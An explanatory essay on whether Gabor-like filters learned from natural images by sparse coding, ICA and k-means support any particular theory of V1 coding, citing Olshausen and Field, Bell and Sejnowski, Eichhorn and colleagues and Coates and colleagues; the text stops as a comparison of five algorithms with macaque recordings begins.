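# Why Gabor-like filters learned from images do not validate any one theory of coding

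## What Gabor-like filters are and why finding them seemed to be evidence

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its cells hardly respond to anything except an edge or a bar of light at one place and orientation in the visual field. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained various learning methods on small pieces of photographs and obtained filters that look much like the patterns these cells respond to. People call both the patterns and the filters "Gabor-like", after the physicist Dennis Gabor, whose theory of communication supplied the formula that describes them.

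Researchers have often taken the resemblance as evidence for a coding theory, a claim about the goal a sensory code serves. The goal might be to keep few cells active at a time, or to make the cells' outputs statistically independent. Whether the resemblance supports such a theory depends on details of the cells, the formula and the photographs.

### Simple cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetized cats while projecting patterns of light on a screen. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field over which one can influence the cell's firing. Modellers now mostly use the term for the pattern inside that region, shown as a small image that is bright where light excites the cell and dark where light suppresses it.

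Hubel and Wiesel classified 233 of their 303 cells as "simple", meaning that the excitatory and inhibitory regions of the cell's field are distinct. The effects of light add up within a region, and the two kinds of region oppose each other, so diffuse light over the whole field produces little or no response. A map of the field made with small spots of light therefore predicts, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to other shapes. Cells in the retina and in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, share these properties, but their fields are circular, with a ring around a centre. The regions of a simple cell's field are divided by straight parallel lines, which give the cell a preferred orientation. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from that orientation usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Spot maps did not predict the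 responses of the other 70 cells, the "complex" ones. One of these responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within its field.

The oriented simple cell is the textbook example of a V1 neuron, but *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* notes that physiologists find receptive fields with no preferred orientation in every layer of V1.

### The Gabor function

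A Gabor function is a sine wave under a bell-shaped window. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted this version to cells in macaque monkeys (the letters u and v replace his primed coordinates):

h(x, y) = A · exp( −u²/(2σᵤ²) − v²/(2σᵥ²) ) · cos(2πfu + φ)

u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The last two lines only shift and turn the coordinates, so that u runs across the stripes and v along them. That leaves eight numbers to fit:

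- A is the amplitude, the overall strength of the pattern.
- x₀ and y₀ give the position of the centre.
- θ is the angle through which the pattern turns.
- σᵤ and σᵥ are the widths of the window across and along the stripes.
- f is the spatial frequency, the number of cycles of the wave per degree of visual angle.
- φ is the phase, which sets where the stripes fall under the window. At φ = 0 the pattern is symmetric, a bar with flanks of the opposite sign. At φ = π/2 it is antisymmetric, light on one side and dark on the other, and suits an edge.

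The product σᵤf is the number of cycles that fit into one window width, so it roughly gives the number of visible stripes. When it is near zero, the pattern is a blob. The usual shorthand for a Gabor-like filter is "localized, oriented and band-pass". The window makes it localized, the stripes make it oriented, and band-pass means that it responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies.

Gabor functions fit the receptive fields of simple cells well. Jones and Palmer (1987) tested this hypothesis, which Marcelja had proposed and Daugman had extended to two dimensions, and found that the residuals were statistically indistinguishable from random error. Gabor functions also fit Ringach's 70 macaque cells well, though many of those cells had blob-shaped receptive fields. But other functions can model the same receptive fields. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*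 uses derivatives of a bell curve as well as Gabor functions. "Gabor-like" therefore describes a fairly broad family of shapes.

### Filters, dictionary elements and preferred stimuli

Take a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from a photograph. Read off the brightness values row by row and the patch becomes a list of 256 numbers, a vector **x**. A linear filter is another list of 256 numbers, **w**, and its output is the dot product

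**w** · **x** = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆

The filter's response is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. This weighted sum is the standard first model of a simple cell, and Hubel and Wiesel's observations translate into it almost directly. Excitatory regions are positive weights and inhibitory regions are negative ones. Diffuse light fails to drive the cell because the weights nearly cancel.

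Since **w** has one entry per pixel, one can print it as a small picture, and papers on learned features usually show a grid of such pictures. But what they print is not always a filter. Many models run in the other direction and build the patch as a weighted sum,

**x** = s₁**a**₁ + s₂**a**₂ + …

where each **a** is a dictionary element (many papers write "basis function") and each s says how much of it the patch contains. A dictionary element is what the model adds to an image. A filter is what it uses to measure one.

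A dictionary element and the filter that detects it can look quite different. Suppose a patch has only two pixels, and the dictionary holds **a**₁ = (1, 0) and **a**₂ = (1, 1). A patch built from them in amounts s₁ and s₂ is (s₁ + s₂, s₂). Subtracting the second pixel from the first recovers s₁, so the filter for s₁ is (1, −1). The dictionary element **a**₁ is a single lit pixel, but its filter is a tiny edge detector. Elements and filters coincide if the elements all have length one and are at right angles to each other, which is generally not true of learned elements.

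Ringach stresses the difference between filters and dictionary elements because the filter is what should be compared with a cell. In independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters with statistically independent outputs, he obtains the filters by inverting the matrix of dictionary elements. In sparse coding, which describes each patch with few active elements, an optimization computes the coefficients and no fixed filter exists, so one has to simulate on the model the experiment physiologists use to map a cell's receptive field. Loxley (2017), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, instead treats filters and dictionary elements as having the same parameters, on the grounds that they share orientation, position and frequency tuning.

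A unit's preferred stimulus is the patch that produces its largest response, among all patches with the same total contrast. For a linear filter, this is the filter itself, since a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. For a nonlinear unit, researchers have to search for the preferred stimulus, and they may learn little about the unit from finding it. For example, a complex cell that responds to a slit at many positions has many patches that drive it almost equally strongly.

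### What photographs have in common

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, took six photographs of outdoor scenes without buildings or roads and split each into waves of different spatial frequencies. The power fell off roughly as 1/f², whereas random static has equal power at all frequencies. Most of the variation across a photograph is therefore gradual, and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Field points out that if images look statistically the same from any viewing distance, we should expect about this falloff, because it puts equal energy into each octave (each doubling of frequency). He also names exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky.

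The other regularity is that Gabor filters of a suitable bandwidth, applied to a photograph, give mostly small outputs and a few very large ones. Intuitively, this is because most places in a photograph are smooth, and edges are rare but strong. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that it has more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian of equal variance. Field passed his six photographs through arrays of Gabor-shaped sensors, keeping the total number of sensors about constant, and measured how much of the total energy came from the most active 1% of them, the most active 2%, and so on up to 20%. With one possible exception among the six, the most active sensors carried the largest share of the energy when their bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, in good agreement with what physiologists had measured in simple cells. This result depends on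 the images as much as on the sensors. The best code for a picture of scattered dots is the pixels themselves, because nearly all of them are zero, and the best code for a sum of ten sine waves is the Fourier transform, which needs ten coefficients out of 65,536.

### Covariance, PCA, whitening and kurtosis in two pixels

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the statistics involved. Let x₁ and x₂ be their values after subtracting the mean from each. Their covariance is the average of the product x₁x₂. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and the covariance is 0.9, so their values are nearly always similar.

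Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Here the first is the scaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the second is the scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 0.1. Whitening then divides each by its standard deviation, so that they are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. In photographs, this strengthens fine detail and weakens gradual variation.

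Rotating the whitened pair by any angle gives two new outputs that are still uncorrelated and still have variance 1, so covariance cannot be used to choose one rotation over another.

Kurtosis can distinguish between rotations of whitened data. For a variable d with mean zero, it is the average of d⁴ divided by the square of the average of d², minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Suppose that two neighboring pixels are equal nine times in ten, making their scaled difference d equal to 0. The rest of the time an edge falls between them, and d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance of d is then 0.1, and its kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7. A Gaussian with this variance would reach a size of 1 in fewer than two of every thousand draws, whereas d does so in one of every ten. Now suppose the sum of the pixels is Gaussian and independent of the difference, and rotate the whitened pair by 45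 degrees. Each new output mixes sum and difference equally, and its kurtosis is only 1.75. A method that looks for heavy tails will therefore pick out the difference, which acts as an edge detector, from all the rotations that whitening allows.

PCA already found the difference in this toy case, but with hundreds of pixels it generally does not find local edges. Field notes that if image statistics are the same at every location, the principal components resemble the waves of a Fourier transform, which spread over the whole patch. Edges also involve relations that pairwise correlations do not capture. In Field's example of an image made of short line segments, if two neighbouring points have the same brightness, a third point further along the line is likely to have it too. According to Loxley, models that learn realistic receptive fields work on such higher-order dependencies, on the assumption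 that an earlier whitening step has removed the pairwise ones.

### From a match to a theory

A Gabor function has the smallest possible joint spread in space and spatial frequency. Because the cells matched this function, Jones and Palmer concluded that "an optimal strategy has evolved" for sampling images in both at once. Their argument did not use photographs. Field, discussing Daugman's work on the same property, objected that a small joint spread does not guarantee an efficient code for any particular set of images, and that a Gabor code would be inefficient for many kinds of image.

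Field proposed a link between the cells and the photographs. He took his results to support Horace Barlow's theory that the goal of vision is to represent the natural world with minimal redundancy, but qualified this heavily. The support was only indirect, because his codes moved redundancy into a form that later stages could exploit, without removing any. He had six images and had tried only two families of filter.

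He had also put the Gabor shape in by hand, so that the photographs could only choose its proportions. The sparse coding result of 1996 dropped that assumption and let the shapes come out of the learning, and from then on the argument usually ran like this:

1. Researchers propose that V1 serves a certain goal, for instance keeping few cells active at a time.
2. They turn the goal into a quantity that a computer can optimize, and optimize it on patches of photographs.
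3. The filters that result are localized, oriented and band-pass, like the receptive fields of simple cells.
4. The proposal about V1 therefore gains support.

The argument is appealing because the model receives no information about cells, and the recordings and the photographs come from separate sources. Ringach attributes the attention these theories received to the suggestion that a few simple principles explain the receptive fields in V1. But step 3 has often rested on a loose resemblance, and Ringach found detailed comparisons scarce. Step 4 also requires a premise missing from the list, that a model with a different goal would have been unlikely to produce the same filters.

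People have drawn two conclusions from such a match, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that V1 optimizes for this goal, or that evolution shaped it as if it did. The second is that the method must have found the components images are really made of, since it arrived at features the brain also uses. Either could be true without the other. V1 might keep its activity sparse to save energy even if images have no true components, or a method might recover real structure in photographs while V1 does something else with them. A version of the second conclusion also arises without any comparison to a brain, whenever researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features inside artificial neural networks and the features look plausible.

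Loxley's experiment is a reason to be careful with the second conclusion. He trained a sparse coding model whose dictionary elements had to be Gabor functions, and fitted their parameters to photographs. The widths of the window changed a great deal during learning, but their ratio, which determines whether a filter is long and thin or short and wide, stayed close to whatever initial value he chose. A reader who saw only the finished filters could easily have mistaken that ratio for a property of photographs.

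## Sparse coding and independent component analysis: two goals, one set of filters

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field replaced the ready-made Gabor shapes of Field's earlier work with random patterns, which a learning rule then shaped using photographs. The rule was based on the conjecture that photographs are sparse, meaning that a few elements from a large set, or dictionary, are enough to describe any one image. The following year, another pair of researchers got similar filters by looking for independent outputs instead. For one kind of dictionary, the two goals lead to nearly the same calculation.

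### Learning a sparse code

Olshausen and Field describe a patch **x** as a weighted sum of dictionary elements **a**ᵢ with coefficients sᵢ. They look for the dictionary and coefficients that minimize

E = |**x** − Σᵢ sᵢ**a**ᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ S(sᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, in which σ is a fixed scale and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. Three penalties, S(s) = |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²), gave qualitatively similar results. All three are smaller when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when the same activity is spread over several. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have squares that add up to about 1. Under |s|, the total penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. Under log(1 + s²), the totals are 0.69 and 0.81.

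Learning alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the coefficients for one patch settle according to

dsᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼsⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(sᵢ/σ)

where bᵢ is the dot product of the patch with element i, Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements i and j, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. Each coefficient gets its drive from the patch and loses some of it to active elements that overlap with its own. If two elements could both account for the same edge, the better one tends to suppress the other. In the second step the coefficients stay fixed, and each element moves by a small multiple of sᵢ(**x** − **x̂**), averaged over many patches, where **x̂** is the reconstruction. An active element thus takes on some of whatever the reconstruction missed. Because the change depends on a unit's own activity and its input, one can rewrite sparse coding as a Hebbian rule, the kind that strengthens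 connections between units active together.

Doubling every element and halving every coefficient lowers the penalty in the cost function without changing the reconstruction. To stop the cost from falling through rescaling alone, Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each element so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

Tests on artificial images made from known sparse components showed that the algorithm does not produce Gabor functions from every input. When the images consisted of a few lit pixels, the learned elements were single pixels, and when they consisted of a few gratings, the elements were gratings. The algorithm also recovered Gabor functions from images made of overlapping Gabor functions, which PCA could not have done because its components are always at right angles. So it finds sparse components when the images have them, but these tests do not show whether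 photographs have them, since the algorithm returns a dictionary for any set of images.

The photographs were ten natural scenes from the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first multiplied the amplitude at each spatial frequency f, in cycles per picture, by f · exp(−(f/200)⁴). The factor f offsets the usual decline in amplitude with frequency, which would otherwise let low frequencies dominate the squared error, and the exponential removes the finest detail. They then trained 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 patches the dictionary was stable, and the vast majority of its elements were localized, oriented and selective for one of several spatial scales. They also mapped each unit's response to single bright pixels, much as a physiologist would, and the resulting receptive fields looked very similar to the elements.

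The elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The receptive fields of simple cells have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field considered these figures reasonably similar. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 with the random starting dictionary to 20 after training. Even the random dictionary had heavy-tailed coefficients, because the settling step makes them sparse whatever the elements look like.

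Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple-cell receptive fields". They did not say that these goals are necessary, and they listed several other algorithms based on similar principles that they thought could all produce the same results. They also wrote that the outcome was unsurprising, because photographs contain localized, oriented structures.

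### Asking for independent outputs

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, learned filters instead of dictionary elements. A square matrix W, whose rows are the filters, turns a patch into a set of outputs **u** = W**x**. An S-shaped function then squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1:

yᵢ = g(uᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ))

Their goal was to maximize the joint entropy of the y's, which means spreading them as evenly as possible over the range available. For two outputs,

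H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one output reveals about the other. It is zero only if the outputs are independent. Raising the joint entropy tends to lower I, but it may also just raise the individual entropies. The procedure is certain to minimize I when g is the cumulative distribution of the true components, up to scale and shift. Bell and Sejnowski did not know those distributions. They relied on their experience with mixed speech recordings, where this g had worked as long as the components were heavy-tailed.

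The update rule is

ΔW ∝ (I + (1 − 2**y**)**u**ᵀ) W

where I now stands for the identity matrix. Since 1 − 2yᵢ equals −tanh(uᵢ/2), learning stops when the average of tanh(uᵢ/2) · uⱼ is 0 for every pair of different outputs and 1 for each output paired with itself. With a straight line in place of tanh, this would only make the outputs uncorrelated. The bend in tanh brings in higher powers of uᵢ, which makes the rule sensitive to dependencies that covariance misses.

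Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 whitened patches, each 12 by 12 pixels, from four photographs of trees, leaves and the like. Most of the filters were localized and oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for symmetric whitening, which changes each patch as little as possible and has small centre-surround filters. Bell and Sejnowski concluded that simple cells can be interpreted as reducing redundancy, as Barlow had conjectured, whether or not the brain uses a learning rule like theirs.

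Their results differed from the sparse coding ones. Most filters responded to high spatial frequencies, and the corresponding dictionary elements were long edges that ran across the whole patch. But when they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, they got localized Gabor patches at several scales, much like his. At least part of the difference therefore came from how the researchers had filtered the photographs, not from the choice between sparseness and independence.

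### Where the two methods coincide and where they part

Suppose the dictionary is complete, with exactly as many elements as the patch has dimensions, and suppose there is no noise. Only one set of coefficients then reconstructs a patch exactly, and it comes from a linear filter matrix W, the inverse of the dictionary. The error term in the sparse coding cost drops out. What remains is the penalty, together with something to prevent W from shrinking to zero. Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2018), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, give the standard ICA cost for this case. For one patch, it is

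Σⱼ S(**w**ⱼ · **x**) − log |det W|

Here S is the negative logarithm of the assumed distribution of the components, and it is usually a smoothed version of |s|. If the patches are white, one can drop the second term and require W to be a rotation. The task is then to find the rotation that gives the sparsest outputs, as in the example with two pixels.

The entropy that Bell and Sejnowski maximize turns out to contain the same expression. By the rule for changing variables,

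H(**y**) = H(**x**) + log |det W| + Σⱼ ⟨log g′(uⱼ)⟩

where the angle brackets are an average over patches. H(**x**) does not depend on the filters, so maximizing the entropy is the same as minimizing the ICA cost with S(u) = −log g′(u). For their S-shaped function this is 2 log cosh(u/2) plus a constant, which is nearly a straight line in |u| once u is large. In other words, the version of independence that they could compute has a sparseness penalty inside it. Bell and Sejnowski say as much, describing their network as ICA with an assumption that the components are heavy-tailed. So the two matches with V1 can hardly count as separate evidence for two theories, and they certainly do not favour one over the other.

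The methods diverge when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the patch has dimensions. The dictionary then has no inverse, and many sets of coefficients describe the same patch. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, use the assumed distribution of the coefficients to select among them. For example, take two pixels and three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One can build the patch (1, 1) from the two single-pixel elements or from the diagonal element alone. The penalty |s| totals 2 for the first option and 1.41 for the second, so sparse coding uses the diagonal element. A linear filter shaped like (1, 0) would still respond to this patch, but the sparse coding unit with that element has a coefficient of zero.

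This competition, which Livezey and colleagues call explaining away, also makes the dictionary less likely to hold several copies of one element. Overcomplete ICA lacks this competition, so it needs an extra penalty to keep its filters distinct. Livezey and colleagues proved that one common penalty fails because some of its best solutions consist of exact duplicates.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) predicted that a unit's response in an overcomplete code would deviate somewhat from a weighted sum of its inputs, because the code uses only the elements it needs. They suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities of simple cells. A method with linear outputs, such as complete ICA, cannot produce this effect, so the nonlinearity could distinguish the two theories even though the filter shapes cannot. However, the nonlinearity would not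 single out sparse coding if another cortical mechanism also produces it.

### Changing the penalty

If the exact definition of sparseness mattered, changing it should change the filters. Hyvärinen and Oja proved in 1998 that the choice hardly matters when the data are a linear mixture of a known number of independent, non-Gaussian sources. Körding, Kayser and König, in *On the choice of a sparse prior*, doubted that photographs meet these conditions, since objects block one another from view and do not occur independently. They compared six objectives on 40,000 patches from videos of natural scenes. Three penalize activity gradually, as Olshausen and Field's penalties do. The others reward kurtosis, reward skewness, or penalize correlations between squared outputs.

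All six objectives produced filters selective for orientation and spatial frequency. The three gradual penalties produced small Gabor-like filters, while rewarding kurtosis produced more elaborate ones. Rewarding skewness produced only dark lines on a bright background, which Körding and colleagues attribute to the many branches against the sky in their videos.

They attribute the similarity mainly to a term that all six objectives shared, which pushes the outputs to be uncorrelated with a variance of 1. With the variance fixed, an output can be small on average only by staying near zero most of the time and occasionally becoming very large. Penalizing activity and rewarding extreme values therefore have much the same effect. The assumed distributions had less influence than one might expect, and the outputs did not follow them even after training.

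A learning rule that rewards any departure from a Gaussian, with no preference for sparseness, still yields mostly Gabor-like filters on photographs. It also yields some filters that spread over the patch and have little orientation. Nearly all the filters of both kinds have outputs with high kurtosis. Heavy-tailed responses in simple cells may therefore reflect the statistics of the images, and are weak evidence that sparseness is a goal of their coding.

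Perhaps the most literal measure of sparseness is the number of nonzero coefficients, which k-means clustering in effect fixes at one. Minimizing this number, known as the L0 penalty, is computationally intractable in general, so many models instead use the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues compared L1 with several penalties closer to L0. At a matched level of sparseness, L1 and the best of the alternatives both produced receptive fields like those in V1, so the shapes of the fields could not settle which penalty V1 uses. But the alternative reconstructed the images about five times better, and L1 needed a dictionary ten times as large to match it. Rentzeperis and colleagues argue that V1 should use something closer to L0 because of this better reconstruction and the energy that neurons consume.

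### Comparing the filters with measured cells

Both founding papers judged the match with V1 largely by eye or by averages. In 1998 van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared ICA filters learned from natural images with simple cells in more detail. Karklin and Lewicki cite this comparison in *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, noting that the learned filters cluster at high spatial frequencies, while cells cover a broad range, and that different sets of photographs can lead to different filters.

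Karklin and Lewicki add that papers often display the filters after whitening, which makes them look more like the receptive fields of cells than they do in the original image space. When they ran sparse coding on photographs with hardly any preprocessing, most elements were antisymmetric, with one light and one dark stripe, whereas phases in V1 are much more evenly distributed.

They then dropped the assumption that the coefficients are independent. Their hierarchical model lets the expected sizes of the coefficients vary together from patch to patch, so a high-contrast patch, for example, can raise many of them at once. Trained on the same photographs, this model gave filters with a wider range of scales and a nearly uniform spread of phases, closer to the cells on both counts. It still had too few filters for low spatial frequencies. If detailed resemblance is evidence, it counts here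 against the plain assumption of sparse, independent coefficients. But ordinary ICA and sparse coding also give similar filters when applied to whitened images, so the improvement might come from the rescaling that the hierarchy performs.

### How much orientation saves

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, asked how much redundancy oriented filters remove. Among rotations of whitened patches, ICA finds the one that removes the most of the dependence left after whitening. If V1 receptive fields are oriented because orientation makes the code efficient, this rotation should remove considerably more dependence than others.

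They used the colour photographs from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which had reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA over PCA. They cut patches of 7 by 7 pixels from these photographs and also made a greyscale version. They compared ICA with PCA, symmetric whitening and random whitening, which applies a random rotation after the whitening step and produces filters with no recognizable structure. They tuned their ICA algorithm to their evaluation measure to give it the best chance.

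Their main measure was the multi-information, which extends mutual information to any number of outputs. In bits per output, the reductions were as follows:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with raw pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Further reduction with PCA | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Further reduction with ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The step from random whitening to ICA accounts for 3.20% of the total reduction in colour and 2.39% in greyscale. The share was similar for larger patches.

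ICA did worse on a test of image compression. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the outputs to a limited precision, rebuilt the patch and measured the error in the pixels. PCA had the smallest error for a given number of bits. Its elements are at right angles and equally long, so converting the outputs back into pixels does not increase the rounding errors. ICA needed up to 1 bit more per output to reach the same error, even with its elements rescaled to equal length.

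A third comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that filter shape is important. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted the whitened patches with a model in which the probability of a patch depends only on its overall contrast. Rotating the filters makes no difference to this model, and it has two free parameters, whereas ICA fits more than ten thousand on the colour patches. Yet its improvement over random whitening was about 1.7 times that of ICA in colour and more than three times in greyscale. Contrast also links the ICA outputs to one another. When Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each output separately across patches, which destroys any dependence between outputs, and rotated the result into the random basis, the distributions were nearly Gaussian. Without shuffling, they are far from Gaussian in that basis, so the outputs of ICA on photographs are not independent.

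These results do not contradict the earlier papers, because oriented filters can be the best linear filters without being much better than others. An optimization procedure returns the best solution it finds, even if many others are almost as good. Efficiency can explain why V1 filters are oriented only if the benefit is large enough to matter to an animal, and we cannot infer the size of the benefit from the fact that a model learns oriented filters.

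Lee and colleagues reported larger improvements, as did Lewicki and Olshausen, who found a gain of 15 to 20% over traditional codes. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that Lewicki and Olshausen used images in which prefiltering had already removed much of the pairwise correlation, so the same saving is a larger share of what remains. They could not explain why their numbers differed from Lee and colleagues' because the earlier estimation procedure was unclear. Eichhorn and colleagues published their own code and data.

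One can reply that a good code might serve purposes other than removing redundancy with linear filters. V1 has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so its purpose is probably not compression. Small statistical dependences may also matter for perception. Eichhorn and colleagues themselves note, for example, that changes in higher-order correlations can alter how a texture looks. But they doubt that this helps the case for linear ICA, because patches generated from the ICA model looked no more like photographs than patches generated from the random model.

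Nonlinear and overcomplete codes are a more promising reply. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki found that learned, oriented wavelets coded images more efficiently than standard wavelets when the set was overcomplete. But Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control, in which a cell's response depends on the surrounding contrast, plays a significant role in removing redundancy from natural images. Their finding fits the success of the contrast model and is evidence for the role of a property of V1 other than orientation.

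Another rationale for sparse coding is that a code with few active cells uses few spikes and therefore little energy. None of the three tests measured this. ICA's advantage over PCA in sparseness is not small, judging by Bell and Sejnowski's kurtosis figures, but those figures do not show how much energy a real cortex would save, because kurtosis is not a measure of spike count.

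## K-means clustering and a comparison of five algorithms

K-means clustering is a general-purpose method for sorting data into a fixed number of groups. It does not explicitly maximize independence or penalize activity. Yet on whitened photographs it learns filters much like those of sparse coding and ICA, so it seems to be a good check on both theories. A Stanford group compared K-means and four other algorithms with recordings from animals, and none of the five matched the recordings clearly better than the others.

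### Clustering patches

To run k-means on patches, choose a number k and start with k points, the centroids, for example k patches picked at random. Then repeat two steps:

1. Assign each patch **x** to the centroid **c**ⱼ for which |**x** − **c**ⱼ|² is smallest.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the patches assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between patches and their centroids, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best arrangement. A centroid, like a dictionary element, is a small image.

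Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, wanted features for recognizing objects and were not modelling V1. They took small colour patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs, and evened out the brightness and contrast of each patch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then compared k-means with three other methods:

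- a Gaussian mixture model, which is a probabilistic form of clustering
- a sparse autoencoder, here a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while keeping the average activity of its hidden units low
- a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model with hidden units that are either on or off, and a similar penalty on their activity

On whitened patches, k-means learned sharply localized filters very similar to those of the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine. It needed no tuning, which Coates and colleagues credit to the whitening. The autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine still learned Gabor-like filters from raw patches, though less clear ones, but k-means needed whitening. In *K-Means, Sparse Coding, Dictionary Learning and All That*, a replication on a programmer's blog, k-means without whitening learned low-frequency patches, in which brightness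 or colour changes gradually.

The two neighbouring pixels from earlier show why. Their scaled sum had variance 1.9 and their scaled difference 0.1. The squared distance between two samples is the squared gap in the sum plus the squared gap in the difference, so on average 95% of it comes from the sum. K-means can therefore reduce the total distance most by dividing the samples into dark, medium and bright groups, rather than by separating those with an edge from those without. After whitening, the sum and difference contribute equally on average.

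A year later, Coates and Ng (2012), in *Learning Feature Representations with K-means*, presented clustering as a fast alternative to training neural networks, while warning that it works well only with the right ingredients. They use a variant called spherical k-means, in which every centroid has length one and a patch may use any multiple of its centroid, including a negative one. The method then minimizes

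|**x** − sⱼ**a**ⱼ|²

with a single element **a**ⱼ for each patch. This is the error term of sparse coding, with a limit of one active element in place of the penalty.

### One set of centroids, two codes

Coates and colleagues turned the centroids into features in two ways. The "hard" code gives 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for all the others. The "triangle" code gives centroid j the value max(0, μ − zⱼ), where zⱼ is its distance from the patch and μ is the average distance over all centroids. With this code, roughly half the units are active for any one patch.

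With 1,600 features, a linear classifier correctly classified 68.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images from the hard code and 77.9% from the triangle code. The autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine reached 73.4% and 72.4%. Both codes use the same centroids, yet switching between them changed accuracy more than switching between the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine. The same grid of Gabor-like pictures can belong to a code with one active unit or a code with eight hundred, so the code cannot be identified from the pictures.

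Coates (2012) concluded more generally in *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning* that many such schemes succeed or fail because of a few easily overlooked factors, often unrelated to the learning method. His conclusion concerned recognition accuracy, but whitening similarly influences the filters' shapes.

### Two rotated sources

To see what k-means responds to, take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂. Each is 0 in 90% of samples and +1 or −1, with equal probability, in the other 10%. They act along perpendicular axes, which we rotate by 30 degrees, so that the two values we measure are mixtures:

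x₁ = s₁ cos 30° − s₂ sin 30°

x₂ = s₁ sin 30° + s₂ cos 30°

Each source has variance 0.1. After the rotation, x₁ and x₂ also have variance 0.1, and their covariance is 0. The variance is therefore 0.1 in every direction, so PCA cannot find the sources. Whitening would only change the scale.

Now cluster the samples in which at least one source is active, with k = 4. In about 95% of these samples exactly one source is active, and the data lie on four points, at 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees. In the other 5% both sources are active, and the data lie on four corners between those points. The best clustering puts one common point and one neighbouring corner in each group. Since the common point occurs 18 times as often as the corner, the corner pulls the centroid only about 3 degrees off the source axis. (If we put the silent samples back, a fifth centroid at zero takes care of them.)

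ICA finds the same directions. The kurtosis of the data along a line at angle θ to a source axis is 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is 7 on the source axes, 4.4 along x₁ or x₂, and 3.5 halfway between the sources, so a method that looks for heavy tails picks the source axes. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that ICA cannot determine the sign, order or scale of the sources. Because the sign is undetermined, ICA returns two axes where k-means returns four centroids. Spherical k-means would also need only two elements, because it allows negative multiples.

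The agreement depends on the sources being rarely active. If both were active in every sample, all the data would lie on the corners, and so would the centroids, 45 degrees away from the sources. A search for high kurtosis would also choose these diagonals, where kurtosis would be −1, over the source axes, where it would be −2. So k-means relies on sparseness, even though sparseness is not part of either of its two steps. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* (Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows more generally that clustering can recover either the ICA filters or the corresponding dictionary, and that whitening is important for this.

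### Five algorithms compared with macaque cells

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the primary sensory areas of the cortex all use similar learning algorithms. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues tested whether any one algorithm could fit data on vision, hearing and touch. They tried ICA, sparse coding, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and a restricted Boltzmann machine.

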